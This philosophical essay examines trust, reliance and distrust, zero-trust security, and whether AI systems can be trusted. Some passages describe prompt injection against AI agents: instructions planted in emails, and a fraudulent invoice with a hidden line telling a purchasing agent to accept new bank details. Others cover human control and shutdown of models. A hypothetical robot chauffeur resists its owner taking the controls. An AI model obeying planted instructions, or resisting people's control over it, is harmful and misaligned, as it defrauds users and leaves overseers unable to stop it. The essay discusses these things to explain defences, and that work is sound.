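# Zero trust toward machines: whether it can be justified and what it demands of AI systems

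## Trust, reliance and distrust

Trust is the attitude of someone who leaves something that matters in another's care and counts on them to look after it. People trust friends with secrets, surgeons with their bodies and strangers with directions. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the same sense. Some hold that trust is a relation between persons, that people can at most rely on a machine, and that nobody should accept what an AI system says or does without checking it. Others reply that people trust ropes and ladders every day and are often right to, or that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who built it. Much of the disagreement is about what trust adds to reliance, and philosophers first distinguished the two with human beings in mind.

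### The neighbour who serves as a clock

Suppose a lecturer leaves for class when he sees his neighbour walk past his door, which she does every day at five minutes to noon. One day she stays in bed and he arrives late. He may be annoyed, but he has no complaint against her, because she never agreed to keep time for him. If she had promised to knock at five to twelve and forgotten, he would have a grievance, even though he would be just as late. This case adapts one from C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which retells a point from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the paper that started the modern discussion. In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

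In the first version the lecturer only relies on his neighbour. To rely on someone is to act on the supposition that she will do something, whatever one thinks of her motives. The philosopher Richard Holton described reliance as planning around the supposition that something will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* points out that this leaves room for doubt. A lecturer who half expects his neighbour to oversleep can still rely on her walk if he has nothing better to go by. Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may keep buying food there because they have nowhere else to buy it, and rely on newly appointed guards to frighten off the poisoner.

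Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something more, which they usually identify by asking what reaction would be fitting if things went wrong. Katherine Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, compares a friend who fails to turn up for coffee with a coffee that fails to keep her awake. She can resent the friend and expect an apology. It would be confused to resent the coffee, although she might fairly resent a barista who served her decaf by mistake. Trust can therefore end in betrayal, not only in the disappointment that follows when mere reliance fails. Holton traced the difference to the stance of the person who trusts, who treats the other as responsible for what she does and is ready to feel betrayed by her.

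The test is good at detecting trust but doesn't explain when a sense of betrayal is justified. If the lecturer feels wronged, we can tell that he was trusting, but not whether he is right to feel wronged. If the neighbour missed the knock because she had fallen down the stairs, betrayal is the wrong reaction, and critics of Holton have pressed this kind of case. It is also unclear whether "betrayal" is the right word for ordinary failures. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most of the later literature has ignored being let down. A forgotten knock is surely a let-down. Some parents also lend a teenager the car while believing that he may well abuse the favour, in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and parents who half expected him to dent the bumper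 are in no position to feel betrayed when he does.

### What trust adds

A better explanation has to identify what the lecturer expects of the neighbour who promised, besides the knock. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) sorts the answers into rational, affective and normative accounts. Rational accounts appeal to a calculation, affective accounts to the trusted person's feeling towards the one who trusts, and normative accounts to what the trusted person ought to do.

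The most minimal answer is that trust adds a favourable forecast. The lecturer judges that the neighbour is unlikely to miss a knock, and her reasons for knocking don't matter. Ryan objects that this is still only reliance, which seems right, because the lecturer could make the same forecast about her daily walk. The political theorist Russell Hardin offered a richer account, in which the neighbour is trustworthy because she wants to keep up her relationship with the lecturer and so counts his interests among her own. This fits many ordinary dealings between people who know little about each other except what each stands to gain.

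The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to Hardin's account of trustworthiness. An employer treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, because his interest in keeping the relationship leads him to serve most of their other interests. If the women knew his reason, they would disagree, and they would be right, even though his conduct is dependable. Trustworthiness therefore seems to depend on a person's motives as well as their conduct.

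Baier's answer was that trust involves relying on goodwill. As a first approximation, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their possible ill will without expecting any. This explains the lecturer's grievance, since he was counting on his neighbour to care whether he got to class. But relying on goodwill is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness without trusting her. And the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism, without expecting goodwill. The patient counts on the doctor to do the job properly even if she finds him tiresome.

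One could save the goodwill account by broadening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, so that the doctor counts as having it. Karen Jones, who at first defended a goodwill account, tried this but later gave it up because goodwill in that sense means only having some positive motive. She later proposed that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. The neighbour knocks because the lecturer is waiting for it, and the proposal leaves open whether love, duty or conscientiousness makes that reason matter to her. It does require her to know that someone is counting on her, whereas Baier thought that people often trust others who are unaware of being trusted.

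Hawley's own account leaves out motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Hawley's example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch. Someone who gets into the habit of eating the leftovers is only relying on the colleague. But if the two come to enjoy eating together, and talk about the next day's menu and how much they look forward to it, the colleague starts to have a commitment to bring lunch and owes an apology on a day when there is none. O'Neill's doctor fits this account most easily, because the doctor's role gives her obligations and the patient relies on her to meet them.

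The choice between these accounts changes what a person looks for when deciding whom to trust. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) draws the contrast for politicians. If trust is about responsiveness, a voter should ask whether the politician is moved to serve the voter's interests. If it is about commitment, the voter should ask what the politician is committed to doing and whether he is doing it. The second inquiry is much easier to carry out, which is a point in its favor.

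Explaining trust through commitment also has problems. Hawley allows commitments that are implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and a commitment that someone never wanted is weak evidence of what she will do. People also sometimes trust others to break a commitment. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed.

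No account of trust has won out. Thomas Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, thinks none will, because speakers stretch a root notion to fit different occasions, so there is no single attitude of trust to find. That may be too quick, but it is a fair warning against settling a dispute by picking a definition. Nguyen points out that the goodwill, responsiveness and commitment accounts all require the trusted party to be someone who can have a motive, respond to a reason or make a commitment. The argument that nobody can trust an AI system starts from this requirement.

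### Distrust, and neither

Not trusting someone is different from distrusting them, as Hawley shows with three of her neighbours. One is not a philosopher and has never offered to write Hawley's book chapter for her. Hawley does not trust her to write it, but does not distrust her either, because the matter never arises between them. Another has offered to look after the garden. Either trust or distrust would be the right attitude towards her, but Hawley does not yet have enough evidence of whether she is dependable to know which. Hawley distrusts only the third, who has promised to turn off her music at midnight but, in Hawley's long experience, never keeps such promises.

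There are therefore three states: trust, distrust and neither, which can be called "non-trust". Distrust is a negative attitude that involves expecting failure or ill will, and it carries a criticism. Someone who doesn't ask a colleague for help because the colleague is very busy has not judged him, so the colleague would have no reason to take offence on finding out, as he would if the reason were distrust. A person can also distrust someone without suspecting malice, since expecting carelessness is enough. Hawley counts this against the goodwill account, which seems to imply that distrusting people means expecting ill will from them.

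Her own definition is that we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment but do not rely on them to meet it. Jason D'Cruz describes an awkward case for this definition too. A financier buys insurance on other people's loans and profits when the borrowers default. He believes they are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do so, yet it sounds odd to say that he distrusts them when he has only placed a bet.

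Hawley's cases suggest that a person can go wrong either by misjudging whether trust is at issue or by recognising that it is and then choosing the wrong attitude. Somebody who felt let down by a neighbour's dowdy jacket would be making the first mistake. So would somebody who treated a friend's promise like a weather forecast and only estimated the odds that she would appear. Hawley thinks that doing this wrongs the friend, because it fails to treat her as a responsible adult. Judging whether withholding trust is an insult, a sensible precaution or neither requires first settling whether trust is at issue.

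### Deserving trust, and the risk of giving it

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, and either can exist without the other. Successful deceivers are trusted without deserving it. Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, deserves to be believed when he denies committing a rape, but a prejudiced jury does not believe him. Trust can also be justified by the available evidence and still be misplaced. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who trusts another person because of favourable performance reports, not knowing that they are forged. Someone who trusts an honest stranger on a guess has well-placed but unjustified trust. Hawley warns that undeserved distrust can become deserved, since a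 person treated as untrustworthy may lose confidence and access to information, and so become less worth listening to.

Trusting is always a risk, because the person trusted may not be trustworthy. O'Neill remarks that trust is redundant where the outcome is guaranteed. Baier argues that the risk persists because people cannot look after everything they care about by themselves, and whoever is well placed to look after a thing, such as a child's nurse, is also well placed to damage it. Looking after something also takes discretion, because no one can list in advance everything the job may require. Even a child sent to post a letter needs the sense to bring it home if the postbox is sealed. The same discretion lets a dishonest helper pass off deliberate harm as an honest mistake. In Baier's view, trust especially exposes people to harm they have not yet noticed.

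### Whether checking excludes trust

An obvious response to such a risk is to monitor the person, but many philosophers hold that someone who does this, at least beyond a certain point, has stopped trusting. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a man who trusts a colleague to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows her car the whole way. He no longer seems to trust her. Simpson makes a similar contrast. Reliance based on threats needs "guard labour", people who watch for disobedience and punish it, while reliance based on trust needs no monitoring or enforcement, which is a large part of what makes trust so useful.

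People can take some precautions without ceasing to trust. Parents who lend their child the car and take out extra insurance still trust the child. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that this is because insurance limits the damage if the trust goes wrong, whereas following the car is an attempt to stop it from going wrong. Nobody has said precisely how much checking is compatible with trust.

Management research defines trust differently. In an influential 1995 model, Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it. In this model, how much people trust depends on how they rate the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and on how trusting they are by temperament. A manager who can inspect the books at any time may therefore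 trust the bookkeeper as much as one who cannot. Baltes and colleagues present this separation of trust from monitoring as a real difference from the philosophers' accounts. They add that monitoring can still affect trust in the model, because an employee under constant surveillance may come to see the employer as less benevolent and so trust the employer less.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Mayer's clause concerns the ability to check, while the philosophers object to repeated checking. A manager who has a key to the filing cabinet but never opens it satisfies both. The hard case is the manager who does open it. Baier, whom opponents of monitoring like to quote, is less strict about this than they are. She describes a husband who entrusts the care of his children to his wife, knowing that she does not share all his aims for them. In her view, he may sensibly go on trusting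 his wife while "increasing his vigilance", and he has to trust her with whatever discretion he leaves her. Trust gives way to mere reliance on his power to punish only if he concludes that fear alone keeps her to her duties, and he should then cut her discretion to almost nothing. If Baier is right, a check replaces trust only in the matters it covers. A man who asks his colleague to ring when she gets home still trusts her with the driving, which he would not be doing if he followed her car all the way.

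## What a zero-trust stance toward machines is

Someone who takes a zero-trust stance toward a machine does not believe it, rely on it or give it permissions by default, and later does so only as far as current checks support. Engineers first developed this policy for office networks, long before anyone applied it to AI, and much of their concern was about the people who used those networks.

### Where the phrase comes from

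Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders away, and anyone who got past it could reach most of what was inside. Security staff compared the network they wanted to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. In *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), a report for the research firm Forrester, John Kindervag argued that the soft centre was the problem, because some attackers were employees.

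His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus and so had access to their clients' passwords. A crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings set up a laptop that downloaded the reports automatically, and it kept running for two years after he left. The gang stole about 30,000 identities. The bureaus never noticed, and the scheme came to light only when one of their customers, Ford's credit company, looked into its bills.

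A firewall does little to stop someone with valid passwords. Kindervag proposed that organizations stop dividing networks into a trusted inside and an untrusted outside. He wanted security staff to protect every resource regardless of where a request comes from, give users only the access their jobs require, and inspect and log all traffic. His profession had adopted the motto "trust but verify" from Ronald Reagan, but he complained that in practice people trusted a lot and verified very little, so he changed it to "verify and never trust".

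Stephen Marsh had already used the phrase "zero trust" in a 1994 doctoral thesis that tried to describe trust mathematically, and by 2004 an industry group called the Jericho Forum was arguing against dependence on the network's edge. Google put a version of the idea into practice after a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009. Under its BeyondCorp programme, access depends on who the employee is and on the state of the device, so an employee gets no more access in a Google office than in a café. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the general design in a standard, SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues). The following year a presidential order directed federal agencies to adopt it.

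### What happens to a single request

Suppose a personnel officer wants to open the staff database from her work laptop. In one arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, software on the laptop sends her request to a component called the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it. The engine first checks her identity, which may require a code from her phone as well as a password. It also checks whether the company recognises the laptop and whether the laptop's software is up to date. Then it checks the rules for this database and any current reports of attacks. It may also consider the time, her location and her past behaviour, so a correct password entered at three in the morning from another continent might not be enough.

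If the engine approves, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database that blocks everyone else. The officer gets only the access needed for the task, a principle called least privilege. For example, she may be able to read records but not delete them. The approval covers this database for this session, so opening the payroll system would require another decision. The system keeps monitoring during the session and can make her log in again if she asks for something new or does something unusual. It can also cut the connection.

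Even this arrangement leaves some things unchecked. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a checkpoint to an airport departure lounge, where everyone has passed through security and nobody checks them again on the way to the gate. The aim is to make that area as small as possible. An administrator who can change the policy engine's rules can also let anyone in. Rose and colleagues therefore want every change to the engine logged and audited, which still depends on somebody reading the log.

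### Trust as a weakness

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if the system's protection fails when the component does, whether or not the component is reliable. Ross Anderson, quoted on a University of York page of *publications on Computer Security*, cites the US Department of Defense's definition of a trusted component as "one which can break the security policy". In his example, you trust your doctor to keep your medical records confidential because your doctor could leak them. You don't trust a stranger in this sense, however much you like or hate him, because he doesn't have your records.

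By "trust", engineers mean the vulnerability that Baier found in trust, without the favourable attitude. In this sense, a patient who thinks her doctor is a gossip still trusts him as long as he holds her file. Engineers want less trust because each trusted part is one more thing whose failure does damage. They use a separate word, "trustworthy", for parts that come with evidence that they won't fail.

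Kindervag has also claimed that trust is an emotion, which is much closer to the philosophers' dispute. In a 2010 report he wrote that security staff must stop trusting packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, "as if they were people", but he didn't call trust an emotion there. "Trust is a human emotion," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Zero-trust networking creator John Kindervag joins Illumio as chief evangelist* (2023). In an interview transcribed in The CyberWire's *CISO Perspectives (Pro) 7.26.24* (2024), he added that it "has no business being in digital systems".

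The arguments in Kindervag's 2010 report don't establish anything so general. He points out that a packet carries only claims about who sent it, that these can be false, and that nothing in it reveals what the sender intends. Those are good reasons to want better evidence about the sender, but they apply equally to an unsigned letter, and they don't show that trust has no place in the mail. His examples of misplaced trust are also about people, and he wants people checked as strictly as packets. If trust belongs among humans, it is odd for a policy based on that idea to deny it to humans too. Kindervag could reply that colleagues may trust each other as much as they like, as long as the network doesn't act on that trust. That seems to me a sensible policy, but it would be just as sensible if trust were not an emotion.

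### From networks to AI

In *Never trust, always verify*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) applied the slogan to AI ethics. They reviewed a hundred reports on trustworthy AI from governments, companies and research institutes, and chose twelve properties that an AI system should have, including fairness, safety, well-being and sustainability. They proposed a verification layer at every phase of an AI project and every interaction between the system and its users. A policy engine, borrowed from network security, would apply the twelve properties before allowing each phase or interaction to proceed.

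It is hard to see how the engine would do this. Software can check in a moment whether a laptop has the latest security patch, but not whether a model promotes human well-being. The verification tools that Tidjon and Khomh mention prove much narrower mathematical facts about neural networks.

Allison Wylde of Cardiff University argued in *Intelligent Virtual Assistants (IVAs)* that people presume trust in AI assistants, while cyber security now requires the opposite. In one example, a six-year-old in Dallas ordered a doll's house. An assistant that checked who was speaking before buying anything would have stopped her. Wylde (2023) then recommended zero trust in *New Norms for AI* as a norm for AI alongside technical standards, which take time to develop and may be out of date when they arrive. Wylde's formula, "verify first and trust later", is much milder than Kindervag's because it allows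 trust after verification. But Wylde stresses verifying identity, and knowing for certain which model wrote an answer does not show that the answer is true.

In 2023, the American organisations Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) applied the slogan to companies. Their *Zero Trust AI Governance* proposes that companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful, instead of leaving regulators or the public to prove that they are. The proposal withholds default trust from developers, so a regulator could adopt it without having any view on whether machines can be trusted.

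The original security problem returned with AI agents, systems that take actions over several steps, such as sending messages or spending money. Rose and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2020. They described how software agents should prove their identity on a zero-trust network as an open issue, and warned that an attacker might trick an agent into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) calls this the "Confused Deputy" problem and explains why AI agents are especially prone to it. They work in natural language, where instructions and data are mixed, so an agent can mistake a sentence planted in an email for an order. Microsoft recommends "Agentic Zero Trust" in response.

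In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The Next Web reported this under the headline *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. The comparison recalls the case of Philip Cummings, who was also an insider.

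Microsoft had published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models a month earlier, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code complements Nadella's argument. It is meant to make models behave well, while his advice is for companies that can't be sure it has worked, and a stop button is most useful to them when a model misbehaves.

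### Three things the slogan can mean

"Never trust a machine" might be a claim about concepts, that people can at most rely on machines because machines are not the kind of thing anyone can trust. It might instead be a rule for belief, which forbids accepting anything a machine reports without checking it. Or it might be a rule for permissions, which limits a machine to the access its present task needs and requires continued checks while the machine uses that access. Writers on zero trust often switch between these meanings, although the differences matter for decisions.

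An AI agent that handles purchases for a small firm might receive an emailed invoice for £4,800 from a furniture supplier. It might then tell the finance manager that the chairs have arrived and the amount matches the order, and ask to pay.

The claim about concepts gives the manager almost no guidance. If she accepts it, she will say that she relies on the agent but does not trust it. If the money goes to a fraudster, she will think it makes no sense to feel betrayed by the agent, though she may well feel betrayed by the company that sold it. But she could still let the agent pay every invoice unsupervised, as she lets a thermostat run the heating, without contradicting herself.

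The rule for belief applies to the agent's report. She should not accept that the chairs have arrived until she has looked at the delivery note or the chairs, and she should compare the invoice with the order herself. She would have to do this even if the agent could not make payments and had only written her a summary.

Under the rule for permissions, the payment system checks the request however honest the manager thinks the agent is. Before any money moves, it confirms that the request comes from the firm's purchasing agent, that the agent's job includes paying suppliers, that the firm already has this bank account on file for this supplier, and that the amount is below a limit. It then allows one payment of £4,800 to that account, after which the permission lapses.

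The two rules catch different mistakes. Suppose a fraudster has put new bank details on the invoice, with a hidden line instructing the agent to treat them as confirmed. Even if the manager believes the report, the payment system blocks the transfer because the account is not on file. Now suppose the supplier and the account are genuine but the chairs never left the warehouse. The request passes every permission check, and the firm pays for chairs it hasn't received unless someone has checked the delivery.

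A person can accept one of the three and reject the others. A philosopher who thinks that nobody can trust a machine may still use a calculator without redoing the sums. A company that requires two directors to sign every large cheque is restricting the permissions of people it trusts completely. A journalist might check every claim a chatbot makes but give it full access to her mailbox. Her colleague might accept its translations without reading them but never let it send a message. Someone could also apply both rules to today's AI systems and still think that a future machine might deserve trust in the fullest sense.

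The claim about concepts supports the rule for belief only with a further premise, perhaps that nothing deserves unchecked belief unless it can be trusted as a person can. People rely on station clocks without checking them, which gives some reason to doubt that premise. The zero-trust stance is a policy, so it consists of the two rules. The claim about concepts is at most one reason for adopting them, and the experience with Cummings is a reason that doesn't depend on it. The rules also can't require checking everything. The manager who consults the delivery note as a check has to accept the note itself, which becomes part of her trusted base, the things she accepts unchecked.

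### Distrust, refusal and healthy distrust

A zero-trust policy starts from what Hawley describes as neither trusting nor distrusting, much as an airport screens every passenger without forming an opinion of any of them. The term sounds like distrust, and some of its advocates' language adds to the confusion. Kindervag tells security staff to assume that all traffic is a threat until they have verified it, and Rose and colleagues tell them to assume that an attacker is already on the network. But people can plan on an assumption without believing it, as they do in a fire drill.

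A zero-trust policy can also respond to favourable evidence. A policy engine may count an account's past behaviour in its favour, and Wylde expects trust to follow verification. But an earlier approval can't settle a new request. If the finance manager began refusing the agent's payments because it had twice sent money to the wrong account, she would be distrusting it on evidence gathered under the policy.

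Zero trust still allows an organisation to use machines. Its purpose is to decide when to grant access, and an organisation that grants none has no need of it. Rose and colleagues point out that an agency could cut a resource off from the network and let staff reach it only through a connected terminal, but they think this is too restrictive in most cases because it could stop people from doing their work. Kindervag even presented zero trust as a way for companies to let employees use Facebook and Twitter. Forrester's *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), a submission to NIST, goes further and promises that data will move freely without being held up for verification. That is hard to reconcile with its instruction, a page later, to assume that all traffic is a threat until somebody has verified it.

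A more recent paper, *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025), does recommend distrust in some cases. It uses the term "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful stance towards certain uses of AI. In one imagined case, a health insurer raises premiums or refuses cover based on a system's estimate of a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. The paper argues that a customer might still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer would profit from overestimating risks, even if it doesn't do so. The customer may also be unable to see how the scoring works, or may think that no machine should make such decisions.

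Healthy distrust is more selective than zero trust. Paaßen and colleagues think a person can trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. They set aside distrust of everything because nobody could practise it. Their point also counts against the rule for belief, "accept nothing unchecked", if taken literally, because a person who tried to check every clock, calculator and search result would have no time left to use them.

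The two also differ in whom they protect. The insurer could follow zero-trust principles fully in running its scoring system, with every request authorised, every record logged and no access beyond what the task requires. This would protect the insurer's data, including the customer's medical records. It would not address the customer's complaint about the premium, which concerns what the insurer is doing with the system. Rose and colleagues state that their principles apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, and not to anonymous public or consumer-facing processes. A customer who wants to dispute the score needs some power over the insurer's decision, which checks inside the insurer's network do not provide.

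## The argument that only persons can be trusted

Philosophers have developed one meaning of "never trust a machine" in more detail than the others. It is the claim that people can at most rely on a machine, because a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. The argument for it has six steps:

1. Trust is more than reliance.
2. The extra element is that the trusted party acts from goodwill, has a commitment, or can answer for a failure.
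3. AI systems have no goodwill and no commitments, and cannot answer for anything.
4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.
5. Calling AI systems trustworthy does harm. It makes them seem human, cheapens trust between people and shifts responsibility away from the companies that make them.
6. So people should not call AI systems trustworthy.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what trust is, while steps 5 and 6 recommend a way of speaking. A person could accept the claim about trust and still reject the recommendation, just as people who know that the sun does not literally rise don't object when a weather forecaster says it does.

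### The European guidelines

Several defenders of the argument had in mind the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" written by the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft in December 2018 and a final version in 2019, which called for systems that are lawful, ethical and robust. Ryan explains that the group acknowledged that people do not usually describe machines as trustworthy, but still wanted to apply the word to AI technology itself, as well as to the organisations that build and use it and the wider systems in which it operates. Ryan objects only to applying it to the technology.

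Some of the harshest criticism came from inside the group. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, describes how two members, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that its few ethicists had served as a "fig leaf". Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called it a marketing story invented by industry. The conceptual objection and the charge of marketing are independent, since someone could reject the idea of trustworthy AI and still regard the guidelines as a sincere attempt at regulation with a badly chosen title, or accept the idea and regard them as advertising.

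### What the burglar lacks

The argument's first step, that trust is more than reliance, is its least controversial. The earlier example of the lecturer who used his neighbour as a clock illustrates it, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) contrasts two further cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month. He relies on her routine to plan his break-in, but he doesn't trust her. Brendan, who is in pain, both relies on and trusts Dr Smith, his doctor for fifteen years, when he makes an appointment.

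The cases don't show what Stan's attitude lacks. It might be an expectation of goodwill, since Jane has none towards Stan. But Jane also isn't there to serve Stan, whereas engineers build a diagnostic system to help patients, so in that respect the system is more like Dr Smith than Jane. Or Stan may be too watchful for his attitude to count as trust, as Nguyen's view implies. On that view, people can trust even a climbing rope once they stop questioning whether it will hold. The first step is therefore compatible with trust in machines, and the argument depends on what its defenders say the extra element is.

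Ryan breaks trust into five components and asks which an AI system can meet. The rational, affective and normative accounts of trust share three of these components and differ on the other two.

| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will do the thing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the other is competent to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
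| Vulnerability to what the other does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A particular motive | No | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

AI can meet some of the components of trust. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home and believe that it is able to, and she will be hurt if it crashes. Ryan accepts that many people lack confidence in AI, but points out that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones. Competence is an engineering problem, except where a task calls for moral judgement.

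### Betrayal and the robot chauffeur

Ryan argues that AI systems cannot betray anyone, and compares them with a computer that will not start, a broken lift and a dog that tears up the sofa. These may disappoint their owners but do not betray them.

Ryan discusses a harder case from the philosopher Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny, installed to put him at ease. His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal because it could not have done anything else given its programming.

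Baier noted that broken trust can also leave people feeling let down, so Tavani's reaction is closer to the reaction to broken trust than most people's feelings about a lift are. Ryan answers that Tavani misplaced his trust, because only full moral agents can betray anyone. That may be true, but then the betrayal test provides no independent evidence, because we can't tell that a feeling of betrayal is mistaken unless we already know that Johnny is not a moral agent. So the argument depends on the last row of the table.

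### The employer who fears the law

An AI system meets every requirement of the rational account, so Ryan has to deny that a favourable forecast amounts to trust. The main counterexample, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is another sexist employer, similar to the one with the daydreams. He treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. If they know this, they will call him reliable but not trustworthy.

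Ryan adds two observations from Onora O'Neill. People sometimes trust those who have let them down, as when they sign a peace treaty with a former enemy. Competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but they may still disagree about whether to trust that person.

The employer is also a problem for the second step of the argument, because he has some of the things it lists but not others. He has no goodwill, but he does have a commitment, since his role obliges him not to mistreat his staff, and he will have to answer for it if he does. If the women still don't trust him, commitment and answerability are not sufficient for trust, and his motive matters too. Hawley could save her account by replying that the women are relying on the courts, not on him, to make sure he meets his commitment. Either way, a defender of the argument can't treat goodwill, commitment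 and answerability as interchangeable. Blanco (2025), a doctoral thesis on trust in AI, grounds trust in moral responsibility, and on that view a machine would have to meet a different standard from the one in Baier's goodwill account.

### Peers, infants, dogs and hospitals

Bryson (2018) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *AI & Global Governance*. Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Because AI is a set of techniques for developing software, its only possible peers are other software techniques, which do not trust anything. Bryson concludes that nobody can trust AI.

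If "peers" means equals, the definition is too narrow, because it excludes a toddler's trust in her mother and a patient's trust in his surgeon. Bryson may mean only that both parties must be the kind of thing that can give and accept promises, in which case this is a version of the commitment account. Describing AI as a set of techniques is also a problem, because people rely on particular systems built with those techniques. A set of techniques cannot be anyone's peer, but it doesn't follow that a system built with them cannot be one, and Bryson's definition does not settle whether such a system could make a promise.

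Infants are a better test of the second step. They are persons, but nobody trusts a six-month-old to do anything, because she can't yet take on a task or understand that someone is counting on her. So the name "persons-only view" is slightly misleading. The argument is about capacities that most persons have and some lack, and it leaves open whether something that isn't a person could have them.

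Defenders of the argument disagree about whether dogs can be trusted. Ryan groups the dog on the sofa with the lift and the computer. Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also denies that people can trust present AI systems but allows that they can trust some animals. On this view, the purpose of trust is to help people cope with depending on others. When someone tells a friend that she is counting on him to keep a secret, she gives him an extra reason to keep it, which makes her less vulnerable. Trust therefore depends on whether the trusted party can respond to it in this way. In a blog post about the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al suggests that a trustworthy dog can, while a parrot that talks on command cannot. A viewer's trust doesn't make YouTube's algorithm recommend better videos either.

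This is an attractive account of what trust is for, but it weakens the case against machines. Ryan's version of normative trust is far more demanding. It requires the trusted party to understand what someone expects of it and to judge whether meeting that expectation would be right. In Ryan's example, a friend promises to keep a secret, learns that it is a kidnapped politician in a basement, and rightly goes to the police. A guide dog could not make that judgement. It responds to its handler's signals, its training and perhaps its affection for the handler. If that is enough for trust, the standard is lower than Ryan's, and engineers might be able to build something that meets it.

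Institutions raise a different difficulty, because a hospital has no feelings of its own. Pepijn Al answers that its staff do, and that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. Jeff Buechner and Tavani argued that people trust networks of humans and machines, including the one that runs an auction on eBay. Ryan replies, much as Al does, that users trust the company or its staff and only rely on the software. Buechner and Tavani's example of poor service on a flight supports this, since the passenger resents the airline without resenting each part of its operations. Ryan's reply works, but it leaves open whether an institution deserves trust because its members feel something or because it has public duties. If duties are enough, a trusted party needs no feelings, and the argument has to rest on whether a machine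 can have duties.

### Whether current models can make a commitment

Ryan's paper is about "narrow" AI, meaning systems for limited tasks such as detecting insurance fraud. Ryan explains that the European guidelines concerned narrow AI and that general AI was still speculative in 2020. Pepijn Al's conclusion is also limited to narrow AI. A language model in 2026 can help with a wide range of tasks and talk about what it is doing. Suppose a tenant tells an AI agent, "I'm counting on you to file my appeal by Friday," and the agent says it will. When she asks it to put a false date on a form, it refuses and explains that this could make her lose her case. It is much less obvious that this agent lacks everything on the list than that a fraud detector does.

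The agent comes closest to passing Pepijn Al's test. YouTube's algorithm cannot learn that a viewer trusts it, but the tenant's sentence is part of the agent's input and can affect what it does next. Its makers might even train it to take more care when someone says they depend on it. One could object that the agent would do the same if the tenant didn't mean what she said, but a friend would also try harder for someone who only pretended to count on him. A better objection is that the agent could change its behaviour without treating the tenant's dependence as a reason, and we have no agreed way to tell the difference in a machine.

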